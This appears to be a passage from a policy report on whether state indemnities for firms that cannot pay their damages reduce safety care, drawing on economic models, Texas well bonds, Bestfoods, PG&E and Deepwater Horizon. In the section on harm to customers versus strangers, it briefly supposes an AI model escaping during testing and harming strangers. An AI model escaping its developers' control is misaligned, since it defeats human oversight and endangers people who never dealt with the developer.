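Suppose a firm owns $100 and has a 50 percent chance of causing $100 of harm. It can reduce the chance to 40 percent by spending $11. This prevents only $10 of expected harm, so the precaution costs society more than it saves, but the firm still gains by buying it. The firm's expected loss falls from $50 to $46.60, which is the $11 it spends plus a 40 percent chance of losing its remaining $89. The victims in effect pay for part of the precaution, because after an accident they collect $89 instead of $100.

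If this happened often, liability would do more to discipline firms that cannot pay than Shavell's model suggests, and an indemnity would remove more care. But the effect almost disappears when accidents are rare. A firm in Beard's position minimizes x + p(x)(y − x), so a dollar of care costs it 1 − p(x) dollars, because it would have lost that dollar anyway if an accident happened. At a 40 percent chance of an accident, the dollar costs 60 cents. At the 0.2 percent chance facing the firm with $5 billion, it costs 99.8 cents. Paying for care out of its assets cuts that firm's spending on care slightly, by less than $20,000 a year, since money spent on care also leaves it with less to lose.

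A sensible owner also might not behave this way at all. Van 't Veld and colleagues point out that a firm at risk of bankruptcy has no reason to keep spare cash where victims could take it, since its owners do better to pay it to themselves as dividends. Every dollar spent on care then reduces dividends by a dollar, so the discount vanishes. Their argument applies to firms without debt. Van 't Veld and Hutchinson (2009), in *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents*, later found that excessive care requires quite specific assumptions even in theory.

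Firms can also have a reason to take extra care that applies even when accidents are rare. In *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004) consider a firm that can spend separately on preventing accidents and on limiting their harm. For example, a ship's owner can buy radar, lifeboats or both. If an accident would bankrupt the firm, it may skip the lifeboats and spend more on radar. Without lifeboats, an accident would cost the firm everything it owns, so it tries harder to prevent one.

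In the illustration, suppose that a $10 million emergency plan would reduce the harm from $100 billion to $4 billion. The best policy would be to adopt the plan and spend another $14 million on prevention. The firm with $5 billion would then remain solvent after an accident, but its expected costs would total $34 million a year. Those costs would be only $26 million if it skipped the plan, spent $16 million on prevention and went bankrupt after an accident. The firm therefore skips the plan and spends $2 million more on prevention than would be efficient with the plan, which makes the chance of an accident 0.2 percent instead of 0.25 percent.

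The public is still much worse off than if the firm had adopted the plan, with an expected harm of $200 million a year instead of $10 million. A skeptic can fairly say that liability is pushing this firm toward the wrong precautions. Even so, a first-dollar indemnity would make things worse, because the firm would stop spending on prevention and still have no reason to adopt the plan.

### Full cover that nobody monitors

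Proposition 3 of Shavell's 1986 paper is about compulsory insurance, but it bears directly on indemnities. When injurers must insure for the full harm, they take efficient care if insurers can see how much care they take and set premiums to match. If insurers cannot see it, injurers take no care, whereas they would usually have taken some without the requirement to insure.

That second part, Proposition 3(b), seems to apply to a state indemnity that covers all damages, costs the operator nothing and comes with no supervision. This is an inference, since Shavell does not discuss such an indemnity there. The firm in his model takes no care because it pays nothing after an accident and cannot lower its premium by being careful. An operator with a free indemnity likewise pays nothing after an accident and has no premium to lower. Shavell's model is the main reason for thinking that liability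 deters judgment-proof firms poorly, but it also implies that a full, unmonitored indemnity would end whatever deterrence there was.

A free indemnity may even be worse than the insurance in Proposition 3(b), because it does nothing to discourage the activity itself. An insurer that expected the firm to take no care would charge it $1 billion a year, the full expected harm, so the firm would go ahead only if the activity earned more than that. Without insurance or an indemnity, the firm with $5 billion goes ahead if the activity earns more than $26 million, and with a free indemnity it goes ahead if the activity earns anything.

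A similar problem arises in banking. Shavell notes that economists who study banks often assume that the government insures depositors without charging riskier banks more. Under that assumption, banks have a reason to make risky loans, and regulators have a reason to require them to hold more capital. The US program that backs private terrorism insurance charges roughly flat rates, and Trout finds the same weakness there. There is evidence that the program has made insurers less careful than similar programs in other developed countries have.

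Defenders of an indemnity have two good replies. First, Shavell makes an exception for injurers whose assets are "extremely low," who would have taken no care anyway. This exception could cover quite a large company if the first useful precautions were expensive enough. Second, the proposition that care falls to zero doesn't specify how far it falls. The firm with $5 billion would cut its spending on care from $16 million, but the fall hardly matters for a firm that was spending almost nothing.

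The other reply is that the state could supervise the operator it indemnifies. If it could observe care perfectly and charge for risk, the first part of Proposition 3 would apply instead, and the firm with $5 billion would spend $46 million a year on care, almost three times what it spends when exposed to liability. No real supervisor could do this completely. Like the insurer of Shavell's nuclear utility, a government inspector might not see how well workers were trained, so even a supervised indemnity could weaken the care that is hardest to observe.

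## What happened when firms with few assets faced more or less liability

Changes in American law since the 1970s have exposed some firms with few assets to more liability and others to less. Economists have measured those firms' responses mostly by counting spills, abandoned wells and pounds of waste.

### Moving hazards to firms that cannot pay

In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of its pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Kepone dust soon covered the plant's floor, and both companies were illegally discharging the chemical into the James River. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was by then worth $32 and never paid. Alberini and Austin (1999) recount the case in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* and ask how common such arrangements are.

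An earlier study of the US economy, Ringleb and Wiggins's *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, looks at workplace hazards that cause disease many years after exposure, so a small company can close before anyone sues. Liability for these diseases became stricter in the early 1970s. Ringleb and Wiggins compare industries between 1967 and 1980 and link the change to a substantial rise in the number of small firms entering the riskiest ones. But they counted firms, not accidents, and anything else that drew small firms into those industries in the 1970s would have produced the same pattern.

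Alberini and Austin compared the number of people injured in chemical spills each year in states whose cleanup programs applied strict liability and in states whose programs required proof of negligence. Most states have such a program, modeled on Superfund, the federal program that makes polluters pay to clean up contaminated sites. In 1987, 27 states applied strict liability, and by 1995 the number had risen to 40.

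Strict liability appeared to cut injuries by about half once Alberini and Austin modeled each state's decision to adopt it. Before that adjustment, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as similar states without it, and about 40 percent more even after allowing for lasting differences between states. Alberini and Austin suspected that states had adopted strict liability because they had so many spills.

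That reversal is the study's weak point. The model predicts which states would adopt strict liability partly from their earlier spills and injuries. But a state with many spills one year will probably have many the next, whatever its law, so the model may not have isolated the effect of liability.

The results by plant size bear more directly on firms that cannot pay, though "small" here means fewer than 20 employees, which is only a rough guide to what a firm owns. In states with strict liability, 1 percent more small plants were associated with 1.24 percent more injuries, while the number of large plants made no detectable difference. In negligence states, injuries rose with the number of large plants instead. Alberini and Austin think large firms may have passed their riskiest work to small ones, as Allied did. The pattern would look much the same if large firms had become more careful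 and small firms had not. Another version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* notes that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown, so either explanation is possible, and both fit Shavell's model.

More recent evidence comes from oil and gas wells, which operators must seal, or plug, once the wells stop producing. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. NBER's 2026 summary of the study, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, puts the typical cost of plugging a well at $20,000 to $180,000. Five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than wells that had not been sold. For wells that large firms sold to small ones, the gap was about 9 points compared with wells that large firms kept.

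Some of these sales may be sensible, since a small operator with low costs can keep an old well running profitably. But NBER reports that transferred wells later produced about as much overall as the others, so longer production does not obviously explain why fewer of them were plugged. Buyers may also have acquired wells that were already harder to plug.

### Texas makes its drillers post bonds

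In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond. Under a typical bond, an insurer or other guarantor promises to pay if the producer fails to clean up. The requirement took effect in March 2002 and applied to each firm when it renewed its annual license, so it covered the whole industry within a year. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used this change to measure what happens when firms can no longer avoid liability so easily through bankruptcy.

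Four-fifths of these firms had yearly revenue below about $1 million, and the smallest fifth took in less than $27,000, which might not cover the cost of plugging a single well. The largest fifth are a natural comparison group because most could already pay for their own cleanup. The figures below come from Boomhower's online appendix, except the change in violations at large firms, which comes from *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study.

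| Outcome | Smaller firms | Largest fifth of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share leaving the industry, year before the rule and year it took effect | 16.5% to 28.3% (smallest fifth) | 7.0% to 7.1% |
| Orphan wells left per lease by departing firms, before and after | 0.089 to 0.029 (smallest four-fifths) | 0.017 to 0.010, within the margin of error |
| Violations of water-protection rules | Down 33% (smallest four-fifths) | No meaningful change |

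Before the rule took full effect, departing firms left about 16 orphan wells a month across the state, which are unplugged wells whose operator has gone. Afterward, they left about 3 a month. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well uncontrolled, fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

Something else might have changed in Texas at the same time, so Boomhower checked every oil and gas rule that the state regulator adopted or amended in 2001 and 2002. Apart from the reform, the changes were mostly procedural. He also compared Texas with Louisiana, which had no such reform. The results were similar, although the estimated fall in blowouts was smaller, at 51 percent. He could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so nobody knows how many of the avoided blowouts would have happened at small firms.

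The cause of the improvement is less clear. The American Economic Association notes that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the industry and that production moved to larger, more law-abiding firms. The smallest 80 percent of firms also cut their output by about 5 percent. Much of the gain may therefore have come from careless firms doing less drilling, not from their becoming more careful. Guarantors also checked a driller's safety record before setting a price, so the Texas results combine the effect of having more to lose with the effect of being screened by an insurer, and ordinary lawsuits don't include that screening.

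The bonds also paid for only a sixth of the state's cleanup costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports that the money available is still not enough to retire the state's thousands of low-producing wells. Making firms liable for part of the harm seems to have been enough to change who drilled and how many wells they abandoned.

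### When parent companies stopped being liable

A 1998 Supreme Court case, *United States v. Bestfoods*, reduced parent companies' liability for their subsidiaries' pollution in some parts of the country. Cleaning up a site on the federal Superfund list costs $43 million on average, which can bankrupt the subsidiary that polluted it. Before the ruling, some federal appeals courts made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary or could have. Others made parents pay only in narrow circumstances, such as fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests, so a parent was generally no longer liable unless it had run the polluting facility itself.

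*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants in regions where parent companies gained protection with plants in regions where parents already had it. Its main comparison is between plants with the same parent, which rules out many other explanations. Over the five years after the decision, plants in the affected regions put 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground. They also became 15 to 17 percent less likely to change their production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment barely changed, which suggests that the plants were taking less care rather than producing more.

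The details also fit the theory. Akey and Appel found that the changes were concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, where the parent was most likely to have had to pay. Plants without a parent company showed no increase in pollution. Around the oral arguments in the case, shares in the most affected parents rose by roughly 1 percent more than those of other parents, so investors apparently expected the old liability to cost these parents some money, but not much.

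The pollution figure may be unreliable because of how the analysis handled zeros. Almost 85 percent of the records show no ground pollution. To include them, Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms, which can distort the results. Poisson regression, a common alternative that handles zeros directly, gives a fall of 5 percent on the same data. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a quarter, so it doesn't establish whether pollution rose or fell. Capponi and Qu (2025), in *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance*, show that Poisson regression can itself be a poor choice for data with many zeros, but they did not reanalyze the pollution data, so the disagreement between the two estimates remains unresolved.

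The finding on pollution-reducing changes avoids this problem because it depends only on whether a plant made such a change, and it is also the better measure of care. Its main weakness is that plants in the affected regions were already making more of these changes than plants elsewhere before 1998. We would expect that difference if liability had been encouraging the changes, but the gap might have narrowed even without the ruling.

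### Firms in trouble, and one very large one

Ohlrogge finds that excess water pollution rises by half as firms approach bankruptcy. This is consistent with the same conclusion, but it has at least two explanations. Owners with little left to lose may stop caring about liability, or the firm may have no cash for maintenance. An indemnity would matter in the first case but make little difference in the second. Akey and Appel add that research on whether distressed firms take more risks in general has mixed results.

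PG&E is a large California utility with millions of customers, and the state already applied a form of strict liability to fires started by a utility's equipment. In November 2018 a worn hook broke on a PG&E power line that was almost a century old. This started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. Two months later PG&E filed for bankruptcy, facing more than $30 billion in possible claims from this and earlier fires.

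The settlement gave individual victims a trust with a nominal value of $13.5 billion, half of it in PG&E shares. By 2024 the trust was paying about 70 percent of each approved claim. PG&E's share price had dropped from about $70 before the fires of 2017 to under $10 in January 2019, and the company paid its ordinary shareholders no dividend for about six years. Those shareholders still kept part of the company, although victims were not paid in full. Owners may have less at stake than the balance sheet implies, because the parties to a real bankruptcy bargain, whereas the simplest models assume that an insolvent firm hands over everything it owns before its victims bear any loss.

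PG&E became more cautious after the Camp Fire. On the day of that fire, it considered shutting off power in the area because of high winds but decided against it. In October 2019, while in bankruptcy, it cut power to about two million people to prevent fires. It later set many lines to switch off within a tenth of a second of a fault, and reported that ignitions in the areas at highest risk fell by about two-thirds. But its equipment still started the Dixie Fire of 2021, which burned nearly a million acres.

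No one knows how much of this change came from liability. PG&E was also on criminal probation for a 2010 gas explosion, under a judge who pressed it to trim trees near its lines. In 2019 the state created a $21 billion fund for future fires, with terms that favored utilities with a safety certificate. And PG&E had faced the threat of ruinous damages all along but had still not replaced the hook.

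### Support for the premise, trouble for the conclusion

The evidence supports much of the view that liability barely deters firms that cannot pay. Before the bond rule, small Texas firms that left the industry abandoned about five times as many wells per lease as large ones did. Small firms are also less likely to plug idle wells, and injuries under strict liability are associated with small plants. Each finding has other possible explanations, but together they make a good case that having few assets makes firms take less care.

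The evidence gives less support to the same scholars' conclusion that a promise to pay the firm's damages would therefore reduce safety only a little. If liability hardly influenced firms with few assets, changing their exposure to it should have had little effect on their behavior, but it seems to have had a considerable effect.

Texas is weaker evidence on this point than it first appears, because the bond rule added exposure and an indemnity removes it. A defender of indemnities could argue that the small drillers were careless in 2001 because liability had no effect on them, so removing it would have done no harm. The Texas results do not refute this. They show that giving these firms more to lose could make them, or the industry as a whole, safer, but not that the little they already had to lose was making them careful.

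The *Bestfoods* ruling is a better test because it reduced firms' exposure to liability, and care appears to have fallen. But the ruling protected only the parent's money and left the subsidiary's assets at risk. An indemnity that paid from the first dollar would protect both. In the earlier illustration, a firm's first $5 billion of exposure prevents more harm than the next $35 billion, so a first-dollar indemnity could do more damage than *Bestfoods* did. The exception is a firm that was already taking no care, as some of the smallest Texas drillers may have been.

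None of these studies covers firms whose damages a government had promised to pay in full, as it has for nuclear contractors, so the evidence that an indemnity would weaken deterrence much is indirect. It still seems stronger than the evidence that it would not, which mostly shows that these firms take too little care rather than none.

### From leaking wells to catastrophes

Before the bond rule, Texas had about one blowout a year for every ten active rigs. The $100 billion accident in this report's first example had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a hundred times lower. A driller with a few rigs can expect a blowout eventually, and a guarantor can look up how often the driller has broken the rules. Neither a firm facing a much rarer accident nor its insurer has such a record to learn from.

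Although the Texas firms are small, a driller with $20,000 in revenue and a well that costs $100,000 to plug is in much the same position as the firm with $5 billion and a $100 billion accident. But every well must be plugged eventually, which gives even a poor firm a strong reason to prepare for the cost or get rid of the well. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything may be easy to ignore.

Superfund liability is more like liability for a catastrophe, because a claim may arrive decades after the pollution, or never, and can exceed the company's value. The EPA filed claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura, and according to Akey and Appel it recovered only a fraction of each after the companies went bankrupt. If plants changed their processes in response to such a distant and uncertain liability, firms can evidently take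 remote losses into account. But the plants produced waste routinely, so managers could measure it and reduce it gradually, whereas they have no comparable measure for a disaster that has never happened.

Trout argues that psychological biases are strongest for catastrophic risks, and expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many venture-backed startups, such as frontier AI. A founder who is sure nothing will go wrong will spend little to avoid being sued. If Trout is right, liability would deter AI firms less than it deterred firms in Texas, and indemnifying them would reduce their care by less. This is probably the best argument for discounting the field studies when the harm is catastrophic, and it applies however much the firm owns.

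Waiting for direct evidence from AI companies would not help much, because only a handful build frontier AI, whereas Boomhower could draw on more than 8,000 oil and gas producers. Suppose ten firms each ran a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of catastrophe, and an indemnity made that risk five times higher. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in the next ten years would still be about 60 percent.

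## Whether reputation and legal costs can do the work of damages

In Shavell's model, an operator with full, unmonitored cover takes no care because damages are its only potential loss from an accident. Real operators can also lose customers and face fines and legal bills, and their managers can be fired or prosecuted. If these losses are large and an indemnity leaves them in place, a promise to pay damages might reduce safety only slightly.

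The earlier illustration shows roughly how large reputation and legal costs would have to be. Suppose the state pays all the damages of the firm with $5 billion. If an accident would still cost the firm $5 billion in other ways, the firm takes as much care as it did before the indemnity. If the accident would cost it $2 billion, it spends about $7 million a year on care, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.5 percent instead of 0.2 percent. If the accident would cost it $1 billion or less, it spends nothing on care.

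Without an indemnity, reputational losses and legal costs add little to deterrence, because the damages from a catastrophe would ruin the firm anyway. If an indemnity covers the damages, the firm survives and its owners have only these other losses to fear.

### Customers can leave and strangers cannot

In 1982 seven people died after taking contaminated Tylenol capsules, and the painkiller's market share fell from 35 percent to 5 percent. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell 2010) collects many such cases. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90 percent after *E. coli* in its products killed one person and made sixty others ill. Audi's US sales fell by 69 percent after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, although a government study later found that driver error was the cause.

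Customers react less when a harm is rare, takes years to appear or is hard to trace to a product. They may also come back, as Tylenol's did. Its market share recovered to 24 percent within months, after its maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away coupons.

Victims who are not a firm's customers cannot punish it by taking their business elsewhere. Polinsky and Shavell note that a pizza parlor that poisons its customers will lose sales, but one whose drivers hit pedestrians probably won't. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the *Exxon Valdez* spill to $23.6 billion in the next. Oil prices also affect revenue, so these figures show only that customers did not desert Exxon in large numbers.

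AI developers could harm both customers and strangers. Trout gives the example of a company whose AI coding agent puts a bug into a customer's core platform and causes widespread shutdowns. That customer can switch to a rival, but people harmed by a model that escaped during testing may never have dealt with the developer.

The distinction between harming customers and harming strangers is less sharp for AI than for pizza. A delivery driver's accident gives diners no reason to worry about the food, but when an AI model has just escaped, a company running a similar model on its own systems has good reason to worry. An AI developer could therefore lose customers over harm to strangers if the accident exposes a fault that also threatens the customers.

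Part of that loss would fall on other developers. Trout expects an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, to damage the whole industry's reputation. Each firm therefore has too little reason to prevent such an accident, because its rivals would bear some of the harm. In the models Trout reviews, reputation also does less to protect customers as competition increases.

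### What polluters lose on the stock market

Researchers can estimate a reputational penalty from share prices. Suppose a company loses $30 million in market value when newspapers first report a spill, and later pays $28 million in fines, damages and clean-up costs. The remaining $2 million is the most that investors seem to have expected it to lose from damage to its reputation.

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) applied this method to 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova. The researchers measured how far each company's share price departed from its normal movement over two days when the press first reported the case. They could document the fines for 148 of the violations.

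The companies lost a statistically significant amount of market value, roughly equal to their legal penalties. Companies with larger penalties tended to lose more. Karpoff and colleagues concluded that the law disciplines polluters and reputation adds little. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the result, then repeated the analysis with newer cases. Share prices fell less, and there was still no significant reputational penalty on average.

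Fraud looks very different. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 firms that US securities regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm, and the estimated reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large. This is probably because a fraudulent firm still needs the people it deceives. Investors and lenders can demand better terms or refuse to deal with it, and customers can go elsewhere, but people living downstream of a polluting factory usually have no such power.

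These results make it hard to rely on reputation to protect strangers, but they do not prove that a catastrophe would carry no reputational penalty. Most environmental violations are much smaller than the accidents at issue here, and the public may treat a disaster differently from a permit violation. The estimates are also noisy. In an earlier version of the research, *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999) could explain very little of why some firms paid larger legal penalties than others. If investors could not predict the penalties either, a fall in share price might reflect fear of a large fine that never came.

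Wehrly points out that the total penalty for a violation should equal its cost to society, so legal penalties need to be larger where reputational ones are small. An indemnity removes part of the legal penalty in those cases.

### The bill for Deepwater Horizon

The *Deepwater Horizon* disaster is the largest test of how much an oil company can lose by harming strangers. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. BP, which operated the well, eventually put its total cost at about $65 billion before tax. The table gives rounded amounts for the main costs and omits some smaller ones.

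| Cost to BP | Approximate amount | Would an indemnity for damages have paid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the spill and cleaning up | $14 billion | Only if it also covered clean-up |
| Claims by individuals and businesses | $20 billion | Yes |
| Economic claims by state and local governments | $6 billion | Yes |
| Harm to natural resources | $8 billion | Yes, if it covered governments' claims |
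| Civil penalty under the Clean Water Act | $5.5 billion | No |
| Criminal case and securities settlement | $4.5 billion | No |

An indemnity for every kind of damages would have saved BP about $34 billion. The remaining $24 billion or so would still have given a company of BP's size a strong reason to be careful. But most of that would have been clean-up costs and government penalties, not lost business.

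Customers punished BP a little for the Deepwater Horizon spill. Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2020), in *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, found that BP stations sold 4.2 percent less fuel in the month after the spill and earned 2.9 cents less per gallon. The fall in price was smaller where BP had advertised its environmental record more heavily before the spill. Advertising can apparently protect a company from some of the damage to its reputation, even if the company does nothing to make its wells safer.

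The stock market's reaction was much larger. BP's shares lost more than half their value, roughly $100 billion, in about two months, which was more than BP eventually paid. Much of the fall probably reflected fear of legal and clean-up costs rather than a reputational penalty. The shares reached their lowest point while the well was still leaking and nobody knew how large the bill would be or whether BP could survive it, and some of the value returned after BP capped the well.

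BP also paid damages that the law might not have required. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million, in addition to clean-up costs. BP waived the cap and, after a meeting at the White House, agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims. Those who expect other pressures to discipline an operator can fairly cite this as evidence.

Waiving the liability cap may have cost BP less than it seems, because the cap did not apply to operators that were grossly negligent or broke federal safety rules. In 2014 a federal judge found that BP had been grossly negligent. BP also needed the government's permission to keep drilling in the Gulf. If the government had already promised to pay the victims, officials would have had less reason to press BP for the money, and BP could have shown goodwill much more cheaply.

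### Can markets and regulators replace lawsuits?

Polinsky and Shavell argue that product liability, meaning a manufacturer's liability to its own customers, is often not worth its cost. Customers already avoid dangerous products, and regulators ban or recall them. Liability should be credited only with the additional safety it produces, which may be small for a widely sold product because the press and regulators watch such products closely.

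Their evidence comes from three industries. Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million defending and paying claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but the rate of fatal accidents did not fall any faster. Lawsuits against makers of a childhood vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about 2 a year to 217, but the vaccine stayed essentially the same. John Graham's study of cars found no measurable effect of liability on deaths. Graham also examined five specific safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's exploding fuel tank, and concluded that publicity and regulation would eventually have led to the improvements without any lawsuits.

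Together, the two sides in a lawsuit also spend more than a dollar on legal costs for each dollar that victims receive. Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* adds that courts have particular trouble judging new products. If courts treat an unfamiliar risk more harshly than a familiar one, they may discourage products that would be safer overall.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, object that none of these studies examines what happens without liability. They compare product safety under stricter liability with safety under the older rules on negligence, warranty and fraud. A company that could already be sued for carelessness might change little when the rules became stricter, but become much less careful if nobody could sue it.

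They also read Graham's study differently, noting its finding that liability contributed to most of the safety improvements and sometimes made them happen sooner. Both readings are accurate, because a lawsuit can speed up a change that would have come anyway. Speeding it up matters a great deal if people are dying in the meantime. Goldberg and Zipursky point to defective Firestone tires, which probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. They also cite a 1983 study in which executives at large firms described liability as a greater influence on product design than regulation or reputation, although the lessons the executives drew from liability were often unclear.

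In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) replied that they had argued that the value of product liability depends on the product, and had never proposed ending it for all widely sold products. They added that their critics had cited no study in which product liability reduced accident rates.

The evidence about customers does not fully support either side. The studies suggest that liability achieves little when added to strong market pressure and close regulation, but they cannot show what would happen if liability were removed. The two sides are closer than the titles of their articles suggest when an indemnity would cover an operator that endangers strangers. Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers, because market pressure does not protect them. Regulation is then the main substitute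 for liability, so their argument supports indemnifying such an operator only if a regulator can ensure that it takes care.

### Lawsuits as a source of information

Reputation can deter a firm only if people find out what it did. Goldberg and Zipursky argue that lawsuits sometimes uncover the facts that later drive customers away or prompt a regulator to act. If so, removing lawsuits would also weaken the pressure from customers and regulators that is supposed to replace them. Polinsky and Shavell accept that lawsuits can reveal such facts, but doubt that this matters much for widely sold products, whose problems tend to come to light anyway.

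The legal scholar Roy Shapira develops the argument in *Law and Reputation* (2020). Outsiders cannot tell from news of an accident whether the firm was unlucky, incompetent or knowingly reckless, and those explanations should affect its reputation very differently. Litigation helps them find out. During discovery, a stage of American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Journalists use these records to explain what went wrong.

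DuPont's pollution around a plant in West Virginia shows how this can work. Litigation brought out internal documents showing that the company had known for years about the dangers of C8, a chemical it used to make Teflon. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2017), Shapira and Luigi Zingales used trial documents to reconstruct DuPont's choices. They concluded that polluting had been a rational gamble, even though it eventually cost the company around $1 billion, because DuPont was unlikely to be caught and any penalty would take a long time to arrive. The lawsuits exposed the company far too late to deter it.

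Lawsuits also do not always inform the public. Firms often settle on condition that the terms and documents stay secret. *The New York Times* reported in 2001 that in 1996 some plaintiffs' lawyers in the Firestone case had noticed a pattern of tire failures but did not tell regulators, because they feared that an inconclusive investigation would hurt their cases.

After a major disaster, official inquiries can reveal much of the information that lawsuits would. Less than two months after the Gulf explosion, and long before any trial, a congressional committee published the email in which a BP engineer called the well a "nightmare well." Lawsuits probably add more information about smaller accidents and near misses, which rarely lead to a national inquiry. That information would matter for catastrophes too if the smaller accidents had the same causes.

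An indemnity need not reduce this flow of information and might even increase it. When a firm files for bankruptcy, most lawsuits against it stop, and lawyers have little reason to spend millions proving the fault of a company that has nothing left. They have a very good reason if the state has promised to pay $100 billion and victims must prove fault to collect. If the state instead pays everyone who was harmed, regardless of fault, victims get their money sooner, but nobody has to investigate the operator to collect it.

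### Legal bills and managers' time

A firm pays to defend itself even when it wins. Engineers must search through old records, and executives spend days preparing to testify. Some of what they hand over may help a competitor or lead to further claims.

These costs are too small to replace damages for a catastrophe. Suppose the firm with $5 billion would spend $300 million on its legal defense after a $100 billion accident. If the state paid the damages and the firm had nothing else to lose, its first dollar of care would save it only about 30 cents in expected legal costs, so it would take no care.

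Legal costs matter more for ordinary accidents. In the earlier example of a firm with accidents of several sizes, the two smaller kinds cost it an expected $20 million a year in damages. If it also spent 50 cents on lawyers for every dollar of damages, a safeguard that halved the number of these accidents would save it $5 million a year in legal costs. With its damages indemnified, the firm would still buy the safeguard if it cost $4 million, but not if it cost $10 million, a price it would have paid when fully exposed.

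Even this holds only if the firm keeps fighting the claims. A firm that does not have to pay the damages can save on lawyers by conceding everything and leaving the state to pay. A sensible government would prevent this, probably by insisting on control of the defense, and may well end up paying for it. The standard clause for US contractors, which covers reasonable litigation costs, also lets the government direct or take over the defense of a claim. The contractor is then left mainly with the staff time spent on the case and any embarrassment over what the case reveals.

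### What managers stand to lose

Managers decide how much care a firm takes, and their losses from a disaster differ from those of its owners. A chief executive whose firm causes a disaster will probably lose the job even if the state pays every claim. BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, left less than six months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Managers who own shares also lose money if the price falls, although an indemnity that saves the company protects some of that wealth.

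The threat of prison could make up for a firm's inability to pay damages, because losing one's freedom is a serious penalty for rich and poor alike. Some safety laws already use this threat. Polinsky and Shavell note, for example, that US law allows up to 15 years in prison for falsifying or withholding information about vehicle safety violations that lead to death or serious injury. A promise to pay a company's damages would not remove the threat of prison.

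How much managers fear criminal punishment depends on how often prosecutors succeed. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation*, followed 2,206 people whom US authorities held responsible for misstated accounts. By the end of the enforcement process, 93 percent had lost their jobs, and 28 percent faced criminal charges and penalties.

After industrial disasters, prosecutors have found it harder to hold individuals responsible. They charged two BP supervisors on the *Deepwater Horizon* with manslaughter but dropped those charges. One supervisor pleaded guilty to a minor pollution offense and received probation, and a jury acquitted the other. Nobody went to prison for causing the explosion. After a 2010 explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine, Don Blankenship, who ran the company, served a year in prison for conspiring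 to break mine safety rules. The jury acquitted him of more serious charges.

Criminal law may do more to stop managers from lying about a danger than to make them spend money reducing it. Fraud usually involves someone who knew that a figure was false. A disaster more often follows from many small decisions by people who each thought the risk was acceptable, and it is hard to prove that any one of them committed a crime.

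Managers may also respond to personal risk in ways that make no one safer. A manager who could go to prison for ignoring a warning has a reason to act on it, but also a reason to keep anyone from writing it down.

### What survives an indemnity

The table shows how each penalty would change as the state's role grows. The entries are judgments based on the evidence above, because no study has compared the four arrangements directly.

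| Penalty | State pays damages | State also pays for the defense | The work is secret | The state is the only customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost customers | Remains, but is weak when strangers are harmed | No change | Outsiders may never learn of a fault | Depends on whether the state can switch supplier |
| Exposure through lawsuits | Remains if victims must prove fault | Remains, but the state may settle early | Mostly gone | The state may want to avoid embarrassment too |
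| Legal costs | Fall if the firm stops fighting claims | Mostly gone, except for staff time | Little further change | Little further change |
| Fines and clean-up costs | Remain unless the indemnity covers them | No change | Harder to impose without open evidence | The state must punish its own supplier |
| Managers' jobs and freedom | Remain | Remain | Weaker, because fewer people can assign blame | Depend heavily on officials |

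Indemnifying operators for their legal defense as well as damages weakens deterrence fairly little, because legal costs are only a small part of what deters catastrophes. Secrecy weakens it more, since almost every other penalty depends on someone outside the firm learning what happened.

The 1953 US Supreme Court case *United States v. Reynolds* shows how secrecy can block a lawsuit. Three civilian engineers had died when an Air Force bomber crashed while testing secret equipment. Their widows sued and asked for the accident report, but the Air Force refused to release it, citing national security, and the Court sided with the Air Force. The report became public decades later, and it described failures to maintain the plane properly but gave no details of the secret equipment.

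Officials with security clearances can still learn what went wrong in a secret project. In principle, a government that is the only customer could punish an operator more effectively than the public could because, unlike ordinary consumers, it can inspect the work and take away all of the operator's business at once.

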